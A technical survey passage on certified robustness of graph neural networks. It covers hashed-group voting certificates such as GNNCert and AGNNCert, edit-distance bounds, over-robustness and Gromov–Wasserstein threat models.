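GNNCert divides a graph's edges into $T$ groups. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, it joins the two node numbers into a string and applies a hash function such as MD5, which always turns the same string into the same large, random-looking integer. The remainder when this integer is divided by $T$ determines the edge's group. Each group gives a subgraph with all the nodes and attributes but only that group's edges. The base model predicts a class for each subgraph, and the class with the most votes wins, with ties going to the lowest-numbered class.

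The hash assigns a group to every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. Adding or deleting an edge therefore changes one subgraph and at most one vote. After $k$ edits, the predicted class $c$ has lost at most $k$ votes and any rival $y$ has gained at most $k$. The prediction is certain to survive if

$$
N_c-k>N_y+k,
$$

where $N_c$ and $N_y$ are the original vote counts. Equality is enough if $c$ wins ties against $y$.

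Suppose there are 30 groups and the vote is 20 to 10.

| Edits | Worst possible vote | If the predicted class wins ties | If the rival wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16–14 | certified | certified |
| 5 | 15–15 | certified | not certified |
| 6 | 14–16 | not certified | not certified |

The certified radius is 5 if the predicted class wins ties and 4 if its rival does. The main theorem in *GNNCert* gives 5 in both cases, but the proof in its appendix and Li and Wang's formula give the correct numbers. A unanimous vote of 30 groups can certify at most 15 edits.

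### Edits to attributes and nodes

GNNCert can also divide the node attributes into groups. It hashes each node's number to assign the node to a group. Each subgraph then keeps all the edges but only the attributes of nodes in its own group, with the rest set to zero. To cover edits to both edges and attributes, GNNCert combines every edge group with every attribute group. With 30 of each, there are 900 subgraphs, and one edit can change 30 votes.

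AGNNCert needs only one set of groups, because a node without edges cannot influence other nodes in a message-passing network. Its edge-centric version uses the same edge groups as GNNCert. If an attacker inserts, deletes or rewrites a node with $d$ edges, those edges are in at most $d$ subgraphs, so the attack changes at most $d$ votes about any other node.

The node-centric version removes the dependence on $d$. It replaces each edge with two directed edges and assigns each directed edge to the group of the node that sends messages along it. All of a node's outgoing messages are then in one subgraph, so changing a node changes at most one vote about any other node, however many edges the changed node has.

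| Method | One edge edit | Rewriting one node's attributes | Inserting or deleting a node with $d$ edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNCert, edges divided | 1 vote | not covered | not covered |
| GNNCert, attributes divided | not covered | 1 vote | not covered |
| GNNCert, both divided (30 × 30) | 30 of 900 votes | 30 of 900 votes | not covered |
| AGNNCert, edge-centric | 1 vote | $d$ votes | $d$ votes |
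| AGNNCert, node-centric | 1 vote | 1 vote | 1 vote |

AGNNCert's limits on node and attribute edits need two qualifications. The target node appears in every subgraph, so editing its attributes can change every vote. In graph classification, a readout that pools over all nodes includes isolated ones, so an inserted node could also change every vote. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* removes isolated nodes from each subgraph for this reason. Li and Wang describe a similar step only for the node-centric version.

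### Certified accuracy and the comparison with smoothing

Xia and colleagues tested GNNCert on eight collections of graphs, including MUTAG, PROTEINS and the discussion threads of REDDIT-B. They used 30 groups and a graph isomorphism network as the base model. On MUTAG, certified accuracy was 92% (58 of the 63 test molecules) for one edge edit. In a variant that divides nodes into groups, it was 59% when the attacker could add or delete one node with any number of edges.

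They also report 90% at one edge edit and 54% at five when the number of groups is 0.3 times the number of nodes. The 54% is hard to explain because certifying five edits requires at least ten groups, and therefore at least 34 nodes, but MUTAG molecules have about 18 atoms on average.

Li and Wang used four networks for node classification and four collections for graph classification. They report certified accuracies of about 70% at 200 edits for nodes and about 60% at 10 edits for graphs. Their stated defaults are 30 groups for node classification and 300 for graph classification. Neither is enough to certify 200 edits, which takes at least 400 groups.

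With only a few predictions, voting over fixed groups can certify many more edits than smoothing. If 30 random votes are unanimous and the allowed error probability is 0.001, the lower bound on the true vote share is only 0.794. At a flip probability of 0.3, this certifies one edit, while 30 unanimous votes over fixed groups certify up to 15. Testing on MUTAG took 8 seconds with GNNCert and 25 to 48 seconds with three randomized methods that used 1,000 noisy graphs each. On Cora-ML, AGNNCert took about 7 seconds, while a smoothing method for defending against injected nodes took 1,658 seconds.

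GNNCert also had higher certified accuracy than the randomized methods in most cases, but the comparison is flawed. Xia and colleagues ran the methods of Wang and colleagues and of Bojchevski and colleagues with the same flip probability of 0.3 for edges and non-edges. The two methods therefore used identical noise, yet the base model's accuracy on MUTAG was 88.9% for Wang and colleagues' method and 67.9% for Bojchevski and colleagues' method. This gap must come from training or implementation, not from the certificates. Using equal probabilities also removed the main advantage of Bojchevski and colleagues' method, which is separate noise for insertions and deletions.

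The disadvantage of the fixed vote is that each prediction uses only a small part of the graph. Adding groups raises the largest possible radius but leaves fewer edges in each. Li and Wang's version of MUTAG, a different collection from the one above, has 4,337 molecules. According to the full version of *AGNNCert*, these have 30.8 edges on average, so 30 groups get about one edge each. Training the base model on subgraphs helps it make predictions from so few edges. GNNCert's ordinary accuracy was at most 3% below that of an undefended network on six collections, and up to 15% below it on REDDIT-B and NCI1.

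### Relabelling changes the groups

Both methods hash node numbers, so relabelling a graph can move its edges to different groups. This changes the subgraphs and can change the vote, even if the base model is invariant.

The four-node path shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three groups and, instead of using the hash, we multiply the two node numbers and take the remainder after division by 3. The base model returns "odd" if a subgraph has an odd number of edges and "even" otherwise, so it is invariant.

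| Path | Edges in group 0 | Edges in group 1 | Edges in group 2 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3-4 | {2,3}, {3,4} | none | {1,2} | "even", 2–1 |
| 2-4-1-3 | {1,3} | {1,4} | {2,4} | "odd", 3–0 |

The unanimous vote certifies "odd" for one edit. But the path 1-2-3-4 is at edit distance 0 from the path 2-4-1-3, and its class is "even". The certificate is correct for edits at fixed node numbers, but it does not guarantee robustness under edit distance.

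Xia and colleagues tested whether the order of the two numbers in the string matters. Certified accuracy on MUTAG was 92% with either the smaller or the larger number first, and different hash functions gave similar results. These tests compare averages, so they don't show that any particular molecule keeps its class when its atoms are renumbered.

Li and Wang discuss the problem for tasks that compare two graphs. An attacker can rewrite a program so that many node indexes change but its behavior doesn't, which breaks the correspondence between the subgraphs. The same can happen with a single graph. One of their datasets consists of graphs of program statements. If the software numbers the statements in order, inserting an unused line near the top changes the number of every later statement.

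### Groups that survive relabelling

One fix is to hash the attributes of an edge's two end nodes. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for certificates against tampering with training data. They hash the two attribute vectors in both orders and add the results, so the edge's group does not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

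The same rule works at test time. Attributes move with their nodes under relabelling, so each group receives a relabelled copy of the same subgraph. If the base model is invariant, the vote is too, and the fixed-label certificate becomes an edit-distance guarantee for edge edits. The attributes must stay fixed, because rewriting those of a node with $d$ edges could move each edge from one group to another and so change up to $2d$ votes.

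Attribute hashing works best when nodes have distinctive attributes, as papers in a citation network do. If a molecule contains only carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and the attributes record only the element, there are six kinds of atom pair. At most six of the 30 groups then contain any edges. The other 24 subgraphs are identical, so the model gives the same answer for all of them, and that answer wins the vote.

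Hashing structural properties of an edge instead, such as the number of neighbours at each end, also keeps the groups the same when nodes are relabelled. But adding or removing an edge can change these properties for other edges. In a graph where no node has more than three edges, inserting an edge between two nodes with three each gives both nodes four, so all six of their existing edges can change groups. Each move alters two groups, so up to 12 votes can change, and the new edge can change one more. A unanimous vote of 30 groups tolerates 15 changed votes, so it certifies one edit instead of 15. With 100 neighbours at each end, a single edit could change every vote.

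Numbering the nodes by a rule based on the whole graph is even worse, because one edit may renumber every node. Assigning edges to groups at random treats all numberings alike, but the vote then varies between runs, and estimating the expected vote again requires sampling.

### A classifier that ignores edges

A model that classifies each node from its own attributes alone gives the same answer after any number of edge edits, so its certified accuracy against such edits equals its ordinary accuracy at every budget. Gosch and colleagues call a certified accuracy below this level trivial, since a model that ignores the edges would do better.

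Gosch and colleagues applied this test to PGNNCert, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*. Its certificates cover changes to the training data, not to the graph at test time. PGNNCert trains a separate classifier on each group, so a changed edge affects one classifier's vote. They ran the published code for the node-centric version with 60 groups. On every dataset they tested, its certified accuracy against edge edits was lower than that of a small network that doesn't use edges.

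Their ordinary accuracies for undefended models show how little room there is above this baseline.

| Dataset | Edge-free network | Graph convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The cause is again the small number of edges per group. On Cora-ML, even without an attack, the accuracy of a plain vote falls below the baseline at about 30 groups, and above 50 groups the subgraphs have almost no edges. Gosch and colleagues therefore add artificial edges within each group between nodes that probably belong to the same class. This restored accuracy and gave certificates above the baseline, but it works only if most edges in the original graph join nodes of the same class.

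AGNNCert needs the same baseline at test time, for a simpler reason. It applies one trained model to all $T$ subgraphs, and a target node with $d$ neighbours receives messages in at most $d$ of them. In the others, the model uses only the node's own attributes, so it always returns the same class. That class gets at least $T-d$ votes and wins whenever $d<T/2$. Nodes in Cora-ML have 5.6 neighbours on average. With $T=400$ and six neighbours, at least 394 votes agree whatever the neighbours are, so the vote gives the same result as a classifier that ignores edges.

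For such nodes, the guarantee extends to edit distance. The node with six neighbours keeps its class after up to 193 edge edits and any relabelling, since it still has fewer than 200 neighbours. An edge-free classifier has the same guarantee with no limit on the number of edits. Its 74.0% on Cora-ML is close to the roughly 70% that Li and Wang report at 200 edits, although the two studies split the data differently.

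In graph classification, the corresponding baseline pools the nodes' attributes and ignores the edges. AGNNCert's node-centric version is also close to this baseline. Each subgraph contains only the nodes of one group, so it keeps an edge only if both ends are in that group. With 30 groups, about one edge in 30 remains. For Li and Wang's MUTAG collection, that is roughly one bond per molecule, counted across all of the molecule's subgraphs. Neither they nor Xia and colleagues compare their certified accuracy with this baseline.

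## Upper and lower bounds on edit distance

Votes over hashed groups can change when the nodes are renumbered, so their certificates do not extend to edit distance. For such a model, one could try to certify against a bound on edit distance that can be computed in polynomial time. Whether the certificate is valid for the true distance depends on whether it uses an upper or a lower bound.

### Which errors are safe

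Suppose $L(G,G')\le\mathrm{GED}(G,G')\le U(G,G')$ for all pairs of graphs. At any budget $k$, the three threat sets around $G$ are nested:

$$
\{G':U(G,G')\le k\}\;\subseteq\;\{G':\mathrm{GED}(G,G')\le k\}\;\subseteq\;\{G':L(G,G')\le k\}.
$$

A certificate for all graphs whose lower bound satisfies $L\le k$ is valid for edit distance, because these include every graph within $k$ edits. The only drawback is that they may also include graphs more than $k$ edits away, which can leave a robust prediction uncertified. A certificate for the graphs whose upper bound satisfies $U\le k$ may be invalid, because this set can omit a graph within $k$ edits on which the class changes. Upper bounds are suited to attacks. If the class changes on a graph with $U\le k$, an attacker can reach that graph in at most $k$ edits.

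The classifier that labels four-node graphs "chain" or "hub" illustrates both errors. It labels every such graph "chain", including the path, except the star, which is two edits from the path. A lower bound of 1 on their distance puts the star in the threat set at budget 1, so the path gets no certificate at that budget, although its true radius is 1. An upper bound of 4 leaves the star out of the threat set at budgets 2 and 3, so the path gets a false certificate at both.

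Edge-flip distance at fixed labels is also an upper bound on GED, so certificates based on it extend to edit distance only if the model is invariant.

The bounds change roles when we ask whether an existing certificate covers a given graph $B$. An edit-distance certificate for the prediction at $A$ with budget $k$ covers $B$ if $U(A,B)\le k$ and does not cover it if $L(A,B)>k$.

### Lower bounds from edges, degrees and eigenvalues

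For two unlabelled graphs with the same number of nodes, the simplest lower bound on edit distance is the difference in their edge counts. The reduction from subgraph isomorphism already used this bound.

Each edit changes the degrees of two nodes by one. Under any matching, the degree differences between paired nodes add up to at most twice the number of edits. Pairing the nodes in order of degree makes this sum as small as possible, so

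$$
\mathrm{GED}(A,A')\ge\tfrac12\sum_i|d_i-d_i'|,
$$

where $d_i$ and $d_i'$ are the sorted degrees.

Relabelling does not change a graph's eigenvalues either. By a theorem of Hoffman and Wielandt, the squared differences between the sorted eigenvalues of two symmetric matrices add up to no more than the squared differences between their entries. One edit changes two entries by 1, which gives

$$
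\mathrm{GED}(A,A')\ge\tfrac12\sum_i(\lambda_i-\lambda_i')^2 .
$$

Allowing any orthogonal matrix in place of the permutation matrix leads to the same number, a relaxation that returns with transport distances.

The four-node path and the three-leaf star both have three edges, so the edge bound is 0. Their sorted degrees are (2, 2, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 1), which gives a degree bound of 1. The path has eigenvalues ±1.618 and ±0.618, and the star has ±1.732, 0 and 0. The squared differences add up to $2(0.1140^2+0.6180^2)\approx0.7899$, so the eigenvalue bound is about 0.39.

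Edit distance with unit costs is a whole number, so we can round the lower bound of 0.39 up to 1. The two graphs also have the same number of edges, so every edit path between them has as many insertions as deletions, which makes its length even. This raises the bound to 2, which is the true distance.

Degrees and eigenvalues pick up different kinds of change.

| Pair of graphs | Edge bound | Degree bound | Eigenvalue bound | Best bound after rounding and parity | True distance |
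|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-node path, three-leaf star | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 2 | 2 |
| Six-node cycle, two triangles | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Four-leaf star, four-node cycle with an isolated node | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The 4 × 4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph are not isomorphic, but every bound in the table is 0 for them because both have 16 nodes and the same degrees and eigenvalues.

A small improvement in a bound can determine whether a prediction has a certificate. At budget 1, the path's threat set under the plain degree bound contains seven graphs up to relabelling, including the star. The parity argument leaves only the five graphs that are within one edit, and the certificate for "chain" holds again.

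### Upper bounds from bipartite matching

Any node matching gives an upper bound on the edit distance, because the edits it requires turn one graph into the other. If we match the star's centre to an end of the path, only one edge of the path coincides with an edge of the star. We then have to delete the other two edges and add two new ones, which makes 4 edits. If we match the centre to an inner node, two edges coincide and we need only 2 edits. The star's leaves are interchangeable, so every matching requires either 2 or 4 edits.

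Bipartite graph matching, a method by Riesen and Bunke, looks for a good matching without trying them all. Bause, Permann and Kriege (2023), in *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations*, describe its steps:

1. For each node of one graph and each node of the other, estimate the cost of pairing them from the nodes and their incident edges. Extra columns or rows stand for deleting or inserting a node.
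2. Find the assignment with the lowest total cost, using the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Read off the edits that this assignment requires, including every edge edit, and add up their costs.

The total in step 3 is an upper bound however crude the estimates in step 1 are, but better estimates usually make it lower. The simplest method that Blumenthal surveys ignores edges. On unlabelled graphs it therefore estimates 0 for every pairing, so it may well match the star's centre to an end of the path and return 4. Another method, BRANCH-CONST, adds half the difference between the two nodes' degrees to the estimate for each pairing when the edges have no labels.

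| | End of the path | Inner node of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the star | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leaf of the star | 0 | 0.5 |

The minimum-cost assignment has cost 1 and pairs the centre with an inner node. The resulting edits have a total cost of 2, so the distance is at most 2. The assignment cost is also a lower bound, the same as the degree bound, because each edge edit is split equally between its two endpoints and so counted once. A single computation therefore shows that the distance is 1 or 2, and parity rules out 1, so the distance is 2.

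Riesen and Bunke's original costs do not halve the edge term, so their assignment cost can exceed the true distance. For example, the four-node path and the four-node cycle are one edit apart, but their assignment cost is 2. Anyone who uses such a method in a proof has to know which of its two totals the software returns.

Because these methods give each pairing a fixed cost, the matching they find may not have the lowest total cost. Bougleux and colleagues write that the result overestimates the distance, and that looking further around each node had reduced the error only marginally. Bause and colleagues, however, compare trees that describe each node's wider neighbourhood and report a much better trade-off between accuracy and running time.

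Local search can improve a matching afterwards. The algorithm REFINE, also in Blumenthal's survey, tries every swap of partners between two matched pairs, keeps the best one and repeats. If it starts with the star's centre matched to an end of the path, one swap lowers the cost from 4 to 2.

Dropping the one-to-one requirement gives a faster lower bound. Riba, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Graph Edit Distance by Graph Neural Networks*, describe the Hausdorff edit distance, which matches each node to its lowest-cost partner and lets several nodes share the same one. This takes quadratic instead of cubic time. With the half-degree costs above, the star's centre and the path's two inner nodes contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. Half of that, 0.75, is a valid lower bound, slightly weaker than the one-to-one bound of 1.

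### Convex graph invariants

Candogan and Chandrasekaran (2019), in *Convex Graph Invariant Relaxations for Graph Edit Distance*, derive stronger lower bounds by convex optimisation. Their starting point is an exact formulation in which a matrix $X$ is a relabelled copy of $A$, and a matrix $E$ contains the edits that turn $X$ into $A'$. The relaxed program is

$$
\min_{X,E}\;\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}|E_{ij}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad X+E=A',\quad X\in\mathcal C_A .
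$$

Here $\mathcal C_A$ is a convex set that contains every relabelled copy of $A$. The factor ½ accounts for each edit changing two entries. Enlarging the set of allowed matrices cannot raise the minimum, so the program gives a lower bound on the distance. The smallest $\mathcal C_A$ is the convex hull of the relabelled copies, but for general graphs this hull has no tractable description unless P = NP.

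Candogan and Chandrasekaran build larger, tractable sets from three properties that relabelling does not change:

- **Eigenvalues.** $X$ may be any weighted average of symmetric matrices with the same eigenvalues as $A$.
- **Stability number.** This is the size of the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. Since it is NP-hard to compute, the program constrains a tractable lower bound on its inverse. The constraint helps when most of the edits to $A$ are deletions.
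- **Maximum cut.** This is the largest number of edges between the two sides of any division of the nodes. The program constrains a tractable upper bound on it, which helps when most of the edits are insertions.

The program is not symmetric in the two graphs, so one solves it in both directions and keeps the larger value. For the path and the star, the eigenvalue constraint gives about 0.20 when $X$ stands for the path and about 0.59 when it stands for the star. In the second case, the optimal $X$ is the path with the weight of its two outer edges reduced from 1 to about 0.71. The bound is below 2 because the program allows these fractional weights, which an unweighted graph cannot have. Rounding up and parity again raise the bound to 2.

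#### When the bound is exact

Candogan and Chandrasekaran prove that the eigenvalue version can return the exact distance. The graph should have few distinct eigenvalues, and the number of edits at each node must be small. The edits also must not be concentrated in the graph's eigenspaces, because that would make the edited graph's spectrum hard to distinguish from the original's.

The condition is simplest for vertex-transitive graphs, in which some relabelling moves any node to any other and leaves the graph unchanged. Let $n$ be the number of nodes, $d$ the largest number of edits at any node, and $\kappa$ the multiplicity of the second most repeated eigenvalue. The bound is exact if

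$$
d\le c\,\frac{n}{\kappa},
$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of distinct eigenvalues. In the 9-triangular graph, the 36 nodes are the pairs that one can form from nine items, and an edge joins two pairs that share an item. Its three eigenvalues have multiplicities 1, 8 and 27, so $n/\kappa=4.5$, while each node has 14 edges. The theorem does not give a value for $c$, so it does not certify exactness for any particular number of edits. For larger triangular graphs, however, the permitted number of edits grows as fast as the degree.

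#### Numerical results

Candogan and Chandrasekaran made between 4 and 200 random edits to this graph, with 1,000 trials for each number of edits. The bound was exact for few edits and remained useful for many.

They also tested graphs chosen to suit the other two constraints. One was a sparse graph with 30 nodes and 39 edges, in which deletions readily increase the stability number. With 80% deletions, the stability constraint gave a bound of at least 40% of the number of edits, even after most of the edges had been deleted. On a 25-node graph with 80% insertions, the eigenvalue and cut constraints each gave bounds averaging more than 50% of the number of edits. The true distance can be smaller than the number of edits, so these percentages may understate how tight the bounds are.

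The most practical test used the carbon skeletons of two families of molecules. The table gives average distances over all pairs, with every edit counting as 3.

| Lower bound from | Alkanes | Polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cut | 4.66 | 12.01 |
| Stability number | 6.12 | 14.52 |
| Eigenvalues | 9.58 | 20.29 |
| All three | 10.72 | 21.60 |
| Best upper bound known in 2019 | 15.3 (exact) | 29.8 |

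The combined bound reaches 70% of the true average for alkanes. For the aromatic molecules, which have up to 28 carbon atoms, it places the average between 7.2 and 9.9 edits.

#### Use in model certificates

Candogan and Chandrasekaran compare two given graphs and do not certify models, and none of the certificates described so far uses their program. One could build a threat set from it by allowing every matrix $X+E$ where $X\in\mathcal C_A$ and the changes in $E$ total at most $k$ edits. This would not help certify an invariant model, for which it is enough to consider $X=A$.

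For other models, a certificate that relies only on convex relaxations can fail for the path even at budget 0. The average of all relabelled copies of the path is a matrix with 0.5 for every pair of nodes, so every convex set that contains all these copies also contains this matrix. The star has the same average because it also has three edges among six pairs. If the model labels every copy of the star "hub", the average margin of "chain" over those copies is negative. A convex lower bound on the margin cannot exceed that average at the shared matrix, so the certificate fails.

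### Learned estimates

Neural networks can predict edit distance much faster than exact solvers can compute it. *GRAIL* (2025) notes that most of these networks return a number without an edit path. The number may be too high or too low, so it can't be used to certify robustness or to show that an attack stays within budget.

Some networks also predict a node matching. *Scaling Graph Similarity Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the edit path recovered from such a matching gives an upper bound, since the path is a real sequence of edits. GEDIOT, from *Computing Approximate Graph Edit Distance via Optimal Transport* (2024), can generate these paths, and it reduced the mean absolute error by 20.5% to 63.8% compared with an earlier network. The cost of its path is a safe upper bound, but its predicted distance can be lower than the true distance.

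An estimate with low average error doesn't guarantee a lower bound. Subtracting $e$ from the estimate would give one if the estimate could never be wrong by more than $e$, but a test set measures only the typical error on similar graphs, which can change considerably on others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models*, tested 20 learned methods on 1.9 million pairs with known distances, from 11 collections of graphs. Eighteen methods had a lower error than the best classical approximation when trained and tested on the same collection, but none did when tested on a different one, where the best learned method had about 1.62 times the error of the classical one.

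Training on several collections improved most methods' results on new collections. Fine-tuning such a model on 100 pairs from a new collection gave a median error 42.9% lower than training on those pairs alone. The lower error is useful for searching a database, where an occasional error does little harm, but there is still no guaranteed maximum error.

Learning can also remove a method's guarantee. The Hausdorff edit distance is a lower bound on the edit distance. Riba and colleagues build their network on it but learn the edit costs, so their distance is no longer a lower bound on the edit distance with the original costs.

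### What an upper bound can prove

Although an upper bound cannot define a safe threat set, it can show that certain certificates are impossible. Suppose a model gives two graphs $G$ and $H$ different classes, all edits cost 1, and $\mathrm{GED}(G,H)\le U$. Then their certified radii satisfy

$$
r_G+r_H\le U-1 .
$$

To see why, let $D$ be the true distance and suppose that $r_G+r_H\ge D$. Follow a shortest edit path from $G$ and stop after $r_G$ edits, or at $H$ if that comes first. The graph at this point is within $r_G$ edits of $G$, so it has the same class as $G$. At most $D-r_G\le r_H$ edits remain, so it also has the same class as $H$. This is a contradiction, because $G$ and $H$ have different classes. Hence $r_G+r_H\le D-1\le U-1$.

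The path and the star have different classes and are two edits apart, so their radii add up to at most 1. The path has radius 1, so the star's radius must be 0, and deleting any edge of the star does change its class to "chain". With the poor matching that gives $U=4$, the argument would only show that the radii add up to at most 3. This is weaker but still true, so using an upper bound on the edit distance is safe here.

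The same argument limits the certified accuracy of every model when it uses correct labels instead of predictions. If two test graphs have different correct labels and $U\le2r$, no sound method can certify correct predictions for both at budget $r$. Suppose a test set of 100 molecules contains 15 such pairs with no molecule in common. At least one molecule in each pair must be misclassified or uncertified, so certified accuracy at budget $r$ is at most 85%. Bipartite matching can search for these pairs quickly, and missing some of them only makes the bound looser.

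### Edits that change the correct answer

The ceiling reflects a more basic objection to certificates, that a small edit may change the correct answer. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms. Without hydrogen, ethanol is the chain C–C–O and dimethyl ether is C–O–C. Deleting ethanol's carbon–carbon bond and inserting a second carbon–oxygen bond produces dimethyl ether, so the two graphs are two edits apart. If the graphs include hydrogen, one hydrogen atom must also move, and the distance is at most 4.

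Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at about −25 °C, so a model that predicts whether a substance is liquid or gaseous at room temperature should predict "liquid" for ethanol and "gaseous" for dimethyl ether. If the graphs omit hydrogen, a certificate for "liquid" at ethanol with budget 2 would prove that the model wrongly predicts "liquid" for dimethyl ether.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, study the same problem for node classification. They compare the model with a reference classifier that stands for the correct answer. Starting from a graph on which the two agree, they distinguish two kinds of failure:

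- In an adversarial example, the edit changes the model's answer but not the reference answer.
- In an over-robust example, the edit changes the reference answer but not the model's.

A constant classifier has no adversarial examples and an unlimited certified radius, but it is over-robust wherever an edit in the threat set changes the correct answer.

Gosch and colleagues generated random graphs with two classes of nodes so that they would know the correct answer exactly. The probability of an edge between two nodes depended on whether they were in the same class, and the attributes also depended on the class. The reference classifier picks the most probable class given the graph, the attributes and the known labels. The attacker could insert or delete a limited number of edges at the target node.

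A few edits can change the most probable class. Suppose a large, sparse graph has two equally common classes, 0 and 1, edges are three times as likely within a class as between classes, and the attributes carry no information. A node whose two neighbours are both in class 1 belongs to class 1 with odds of about 9 to 1. Inserting three edges from it to class 0 nodes divides these odds by 27, leaving about 1 to 3. A certificate for class 1 at budget 3 would cover a graph on which class 0 is more likely.

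Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes, the correct answer had changed in a large fraction of the graphs in commonly used threat sets. Every graph neural network they tested was over-robust, and a considerable part of what usually counts as robustness was over-robustness. They observed similar patterns on real graphs, where the true reference classifier is unknown.

How serious this is depends on what the edit represents. If a fraudster adds links to honest users, the account is still fraudulent, so the model's prediction should stay the same. But the model's only input is the edited graph, and an honest account could have the same links. If most accounts with such links are honest, a model that labels them all fraudulent will usually be wrong. Molecules don't have this ambiguity, because the edited graph describes a different substance.

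One response is to change the distance. *GEDAN* (Leonardi, Orsi and colleagues, 2025) argues that structural and functional distances rarely coincide in real data, and it learns edit costs that depend on an edit's context. An edit that changes a molecule's function could then cost more than one that does not. The weighted certificates described earlier set only one cost for each type of edit, regardless of context.

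Gosch and colleagues instead change the model and the definition of robustness. Letting a network use the known labels of the training nodes at test time made it much less over-robust without reducing test accuracy. They also prove that some classifier is optimal in both accuracy and robustness for a node newly added to a labelled graph, if robustness requires the classifier's answer to change exactly when the reference answer does. A certificate for a whole edit-distance ball does not meet this condition, because it requires the same answer throughout the ball, even where the reference answer changes.

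## Certificates for transport distances between graphs

Edit distance gives every edge the same weight, however much the rest of the graph depends on it. Transport distances instead weight an edit by how much it changes the graph's structure. The Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) discrepancy measures changes in the distances between nodes, but it is hard to compute. Tree mover's distance can be computed in polynomial time and measures changes in the neighbourhoods from which nodes receive messages.

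### Soft node matching

To compare two graphs with $n$ nodes each, let $C_{ij}$ be the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$ in the first graph, and $D_{kl}$ the distance between nodes $k$ and $l$ in the second. This base distance can be the number of edges on the shortest path. It can also be the resistance distance, which is the electrical resistance between two nodes if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. The two agree on trees, and extra routes between nodes lower the resistance. With equal weights for all nodes, the GW discrepancy is

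$$
\mathrm{GW}(C,D)=\frac1{n^2}\min_{P}\sum_{i,j,k,l}(C_{ij}-D_{kl})^2P_{ik}P_{jl}.
$$

The entries of $P$ are non-negative, and each row and column adds up to 1. The entry $P_{ik}$ is the share of node $i$ that the matching assigns to node $k$, so a node may be split among several partners. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, the sum compares the distance between each pair of nodes with the distance between their partners.

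For the four-node path and the three-leaf star, the best matching maps the star's centre to an inner node of the path. Three of the six distances between nodes then agree, and the other three differ by 1. The formula counts each pair of nodes twice, so the discrepancy is $6/16=0.375$.

Soft matchings form a convex set, but the objective multiplies entries of $P$ by each other. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) shows that the problem is non-convex for every input, but its author knew of no proof that it is NP-hard. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026) prove in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* that computing the distance is NP-hard, even for two simple graphs with the same number of nodes and equal node weights. They write that many papers had claimed NP-hardness but that, as far as they know, none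 had proved it correctly.

*A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) gives a simpler proof for squared differences, again by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. One matrix has entry 1 for neighbours on an $n$-node cycle and 2 for all other pairs. The other has an entry slightly below 2 for each pair of nodes adjacent in a graph $H$ and 2 for all other pairs. The discrepancy is lowest when as many cycle edges as possible align with edges of $H$, and all $n$ can align only if $H$ has a Hamiltonian cycle.

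Soh must also show that no soft matching does better than every permutation. Both matrices consist of squared distances between points in Euclidean space, and he proves that for such matrices some permutation is always among the best soft matchings. Resistance distances are also squared Euclidean distances, so a soft matching never gives a lower GW discrepancy between two resistance matrices than the best permutation does.

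### Edit distance as a special case

The base matrices need not contain distances. If they are the adjacency matrices $A$ and $A'$, then $(A_{ij}-A'_{kl})^2$ is 1 when an edge joins exactly one of the two pairs, and 0 otherwise. For a permutation matrix, the sum counts every mismatched pair twice, so

$$
\frac1{n^2}\min_{P\text{ a permutation}}\sum_{i,j,k,l}(A_{ij}-A'_{kl})^2P_{ik}P_{jl}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{GED}(A,A')}{n^2}.
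$$

For the path and the star this is $2\times2/16=0.25$. The minimum over soft matchings can't be higher, because soft matchings include permutations. A certificate for all graphs with $\mathrm{GW}(A,A')\le 2k/n^2$ would therefore cover every graph within $k$ edge edits. The existing certificate uses resistance distances instead, so it doesn't have this link to edit distance.

### Orthogonal matrices in place of permutations

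*Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* (Jin, Yu and Zhang, 2022) gives a certificate against an attacker with budgets for the edge flips at each node and in total. A transport budget $\delta$ also limits the orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy between the edited graph and the original. The proof replaces this discrepancy with a lower bound, which can only enlarge the threat set.

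A permutation matrix has non-negative entries, rows and columns that add up to 1, and the orthogonality property $P^{\top}P=I$. Together, these requirements leave only permutations. The GW discrepancy drops orthogonality. The orthogonal GW discrepancy (OGW) keeps it and allows negative entries:

$$
\mathrm{OGW}(C,D)=\frac1{n^2}\min_{P}\;\lVert C-PDP^{\top}\rVert^2,
$$

where $P$ is orthogonal with rows and columns that add up to 1, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries. OGW never exceeds the value for the best permutation. The paper that introduced it, Jin, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Discrepancy with Efficient Lower Bound*, stresses that it need not be a lower or upper bound on GW. But with resistance distances, Soh's result makes GW equal to the value for the best permutation. OGW is then at most GW, and its threat set contains the GW threat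 set at the same budget.

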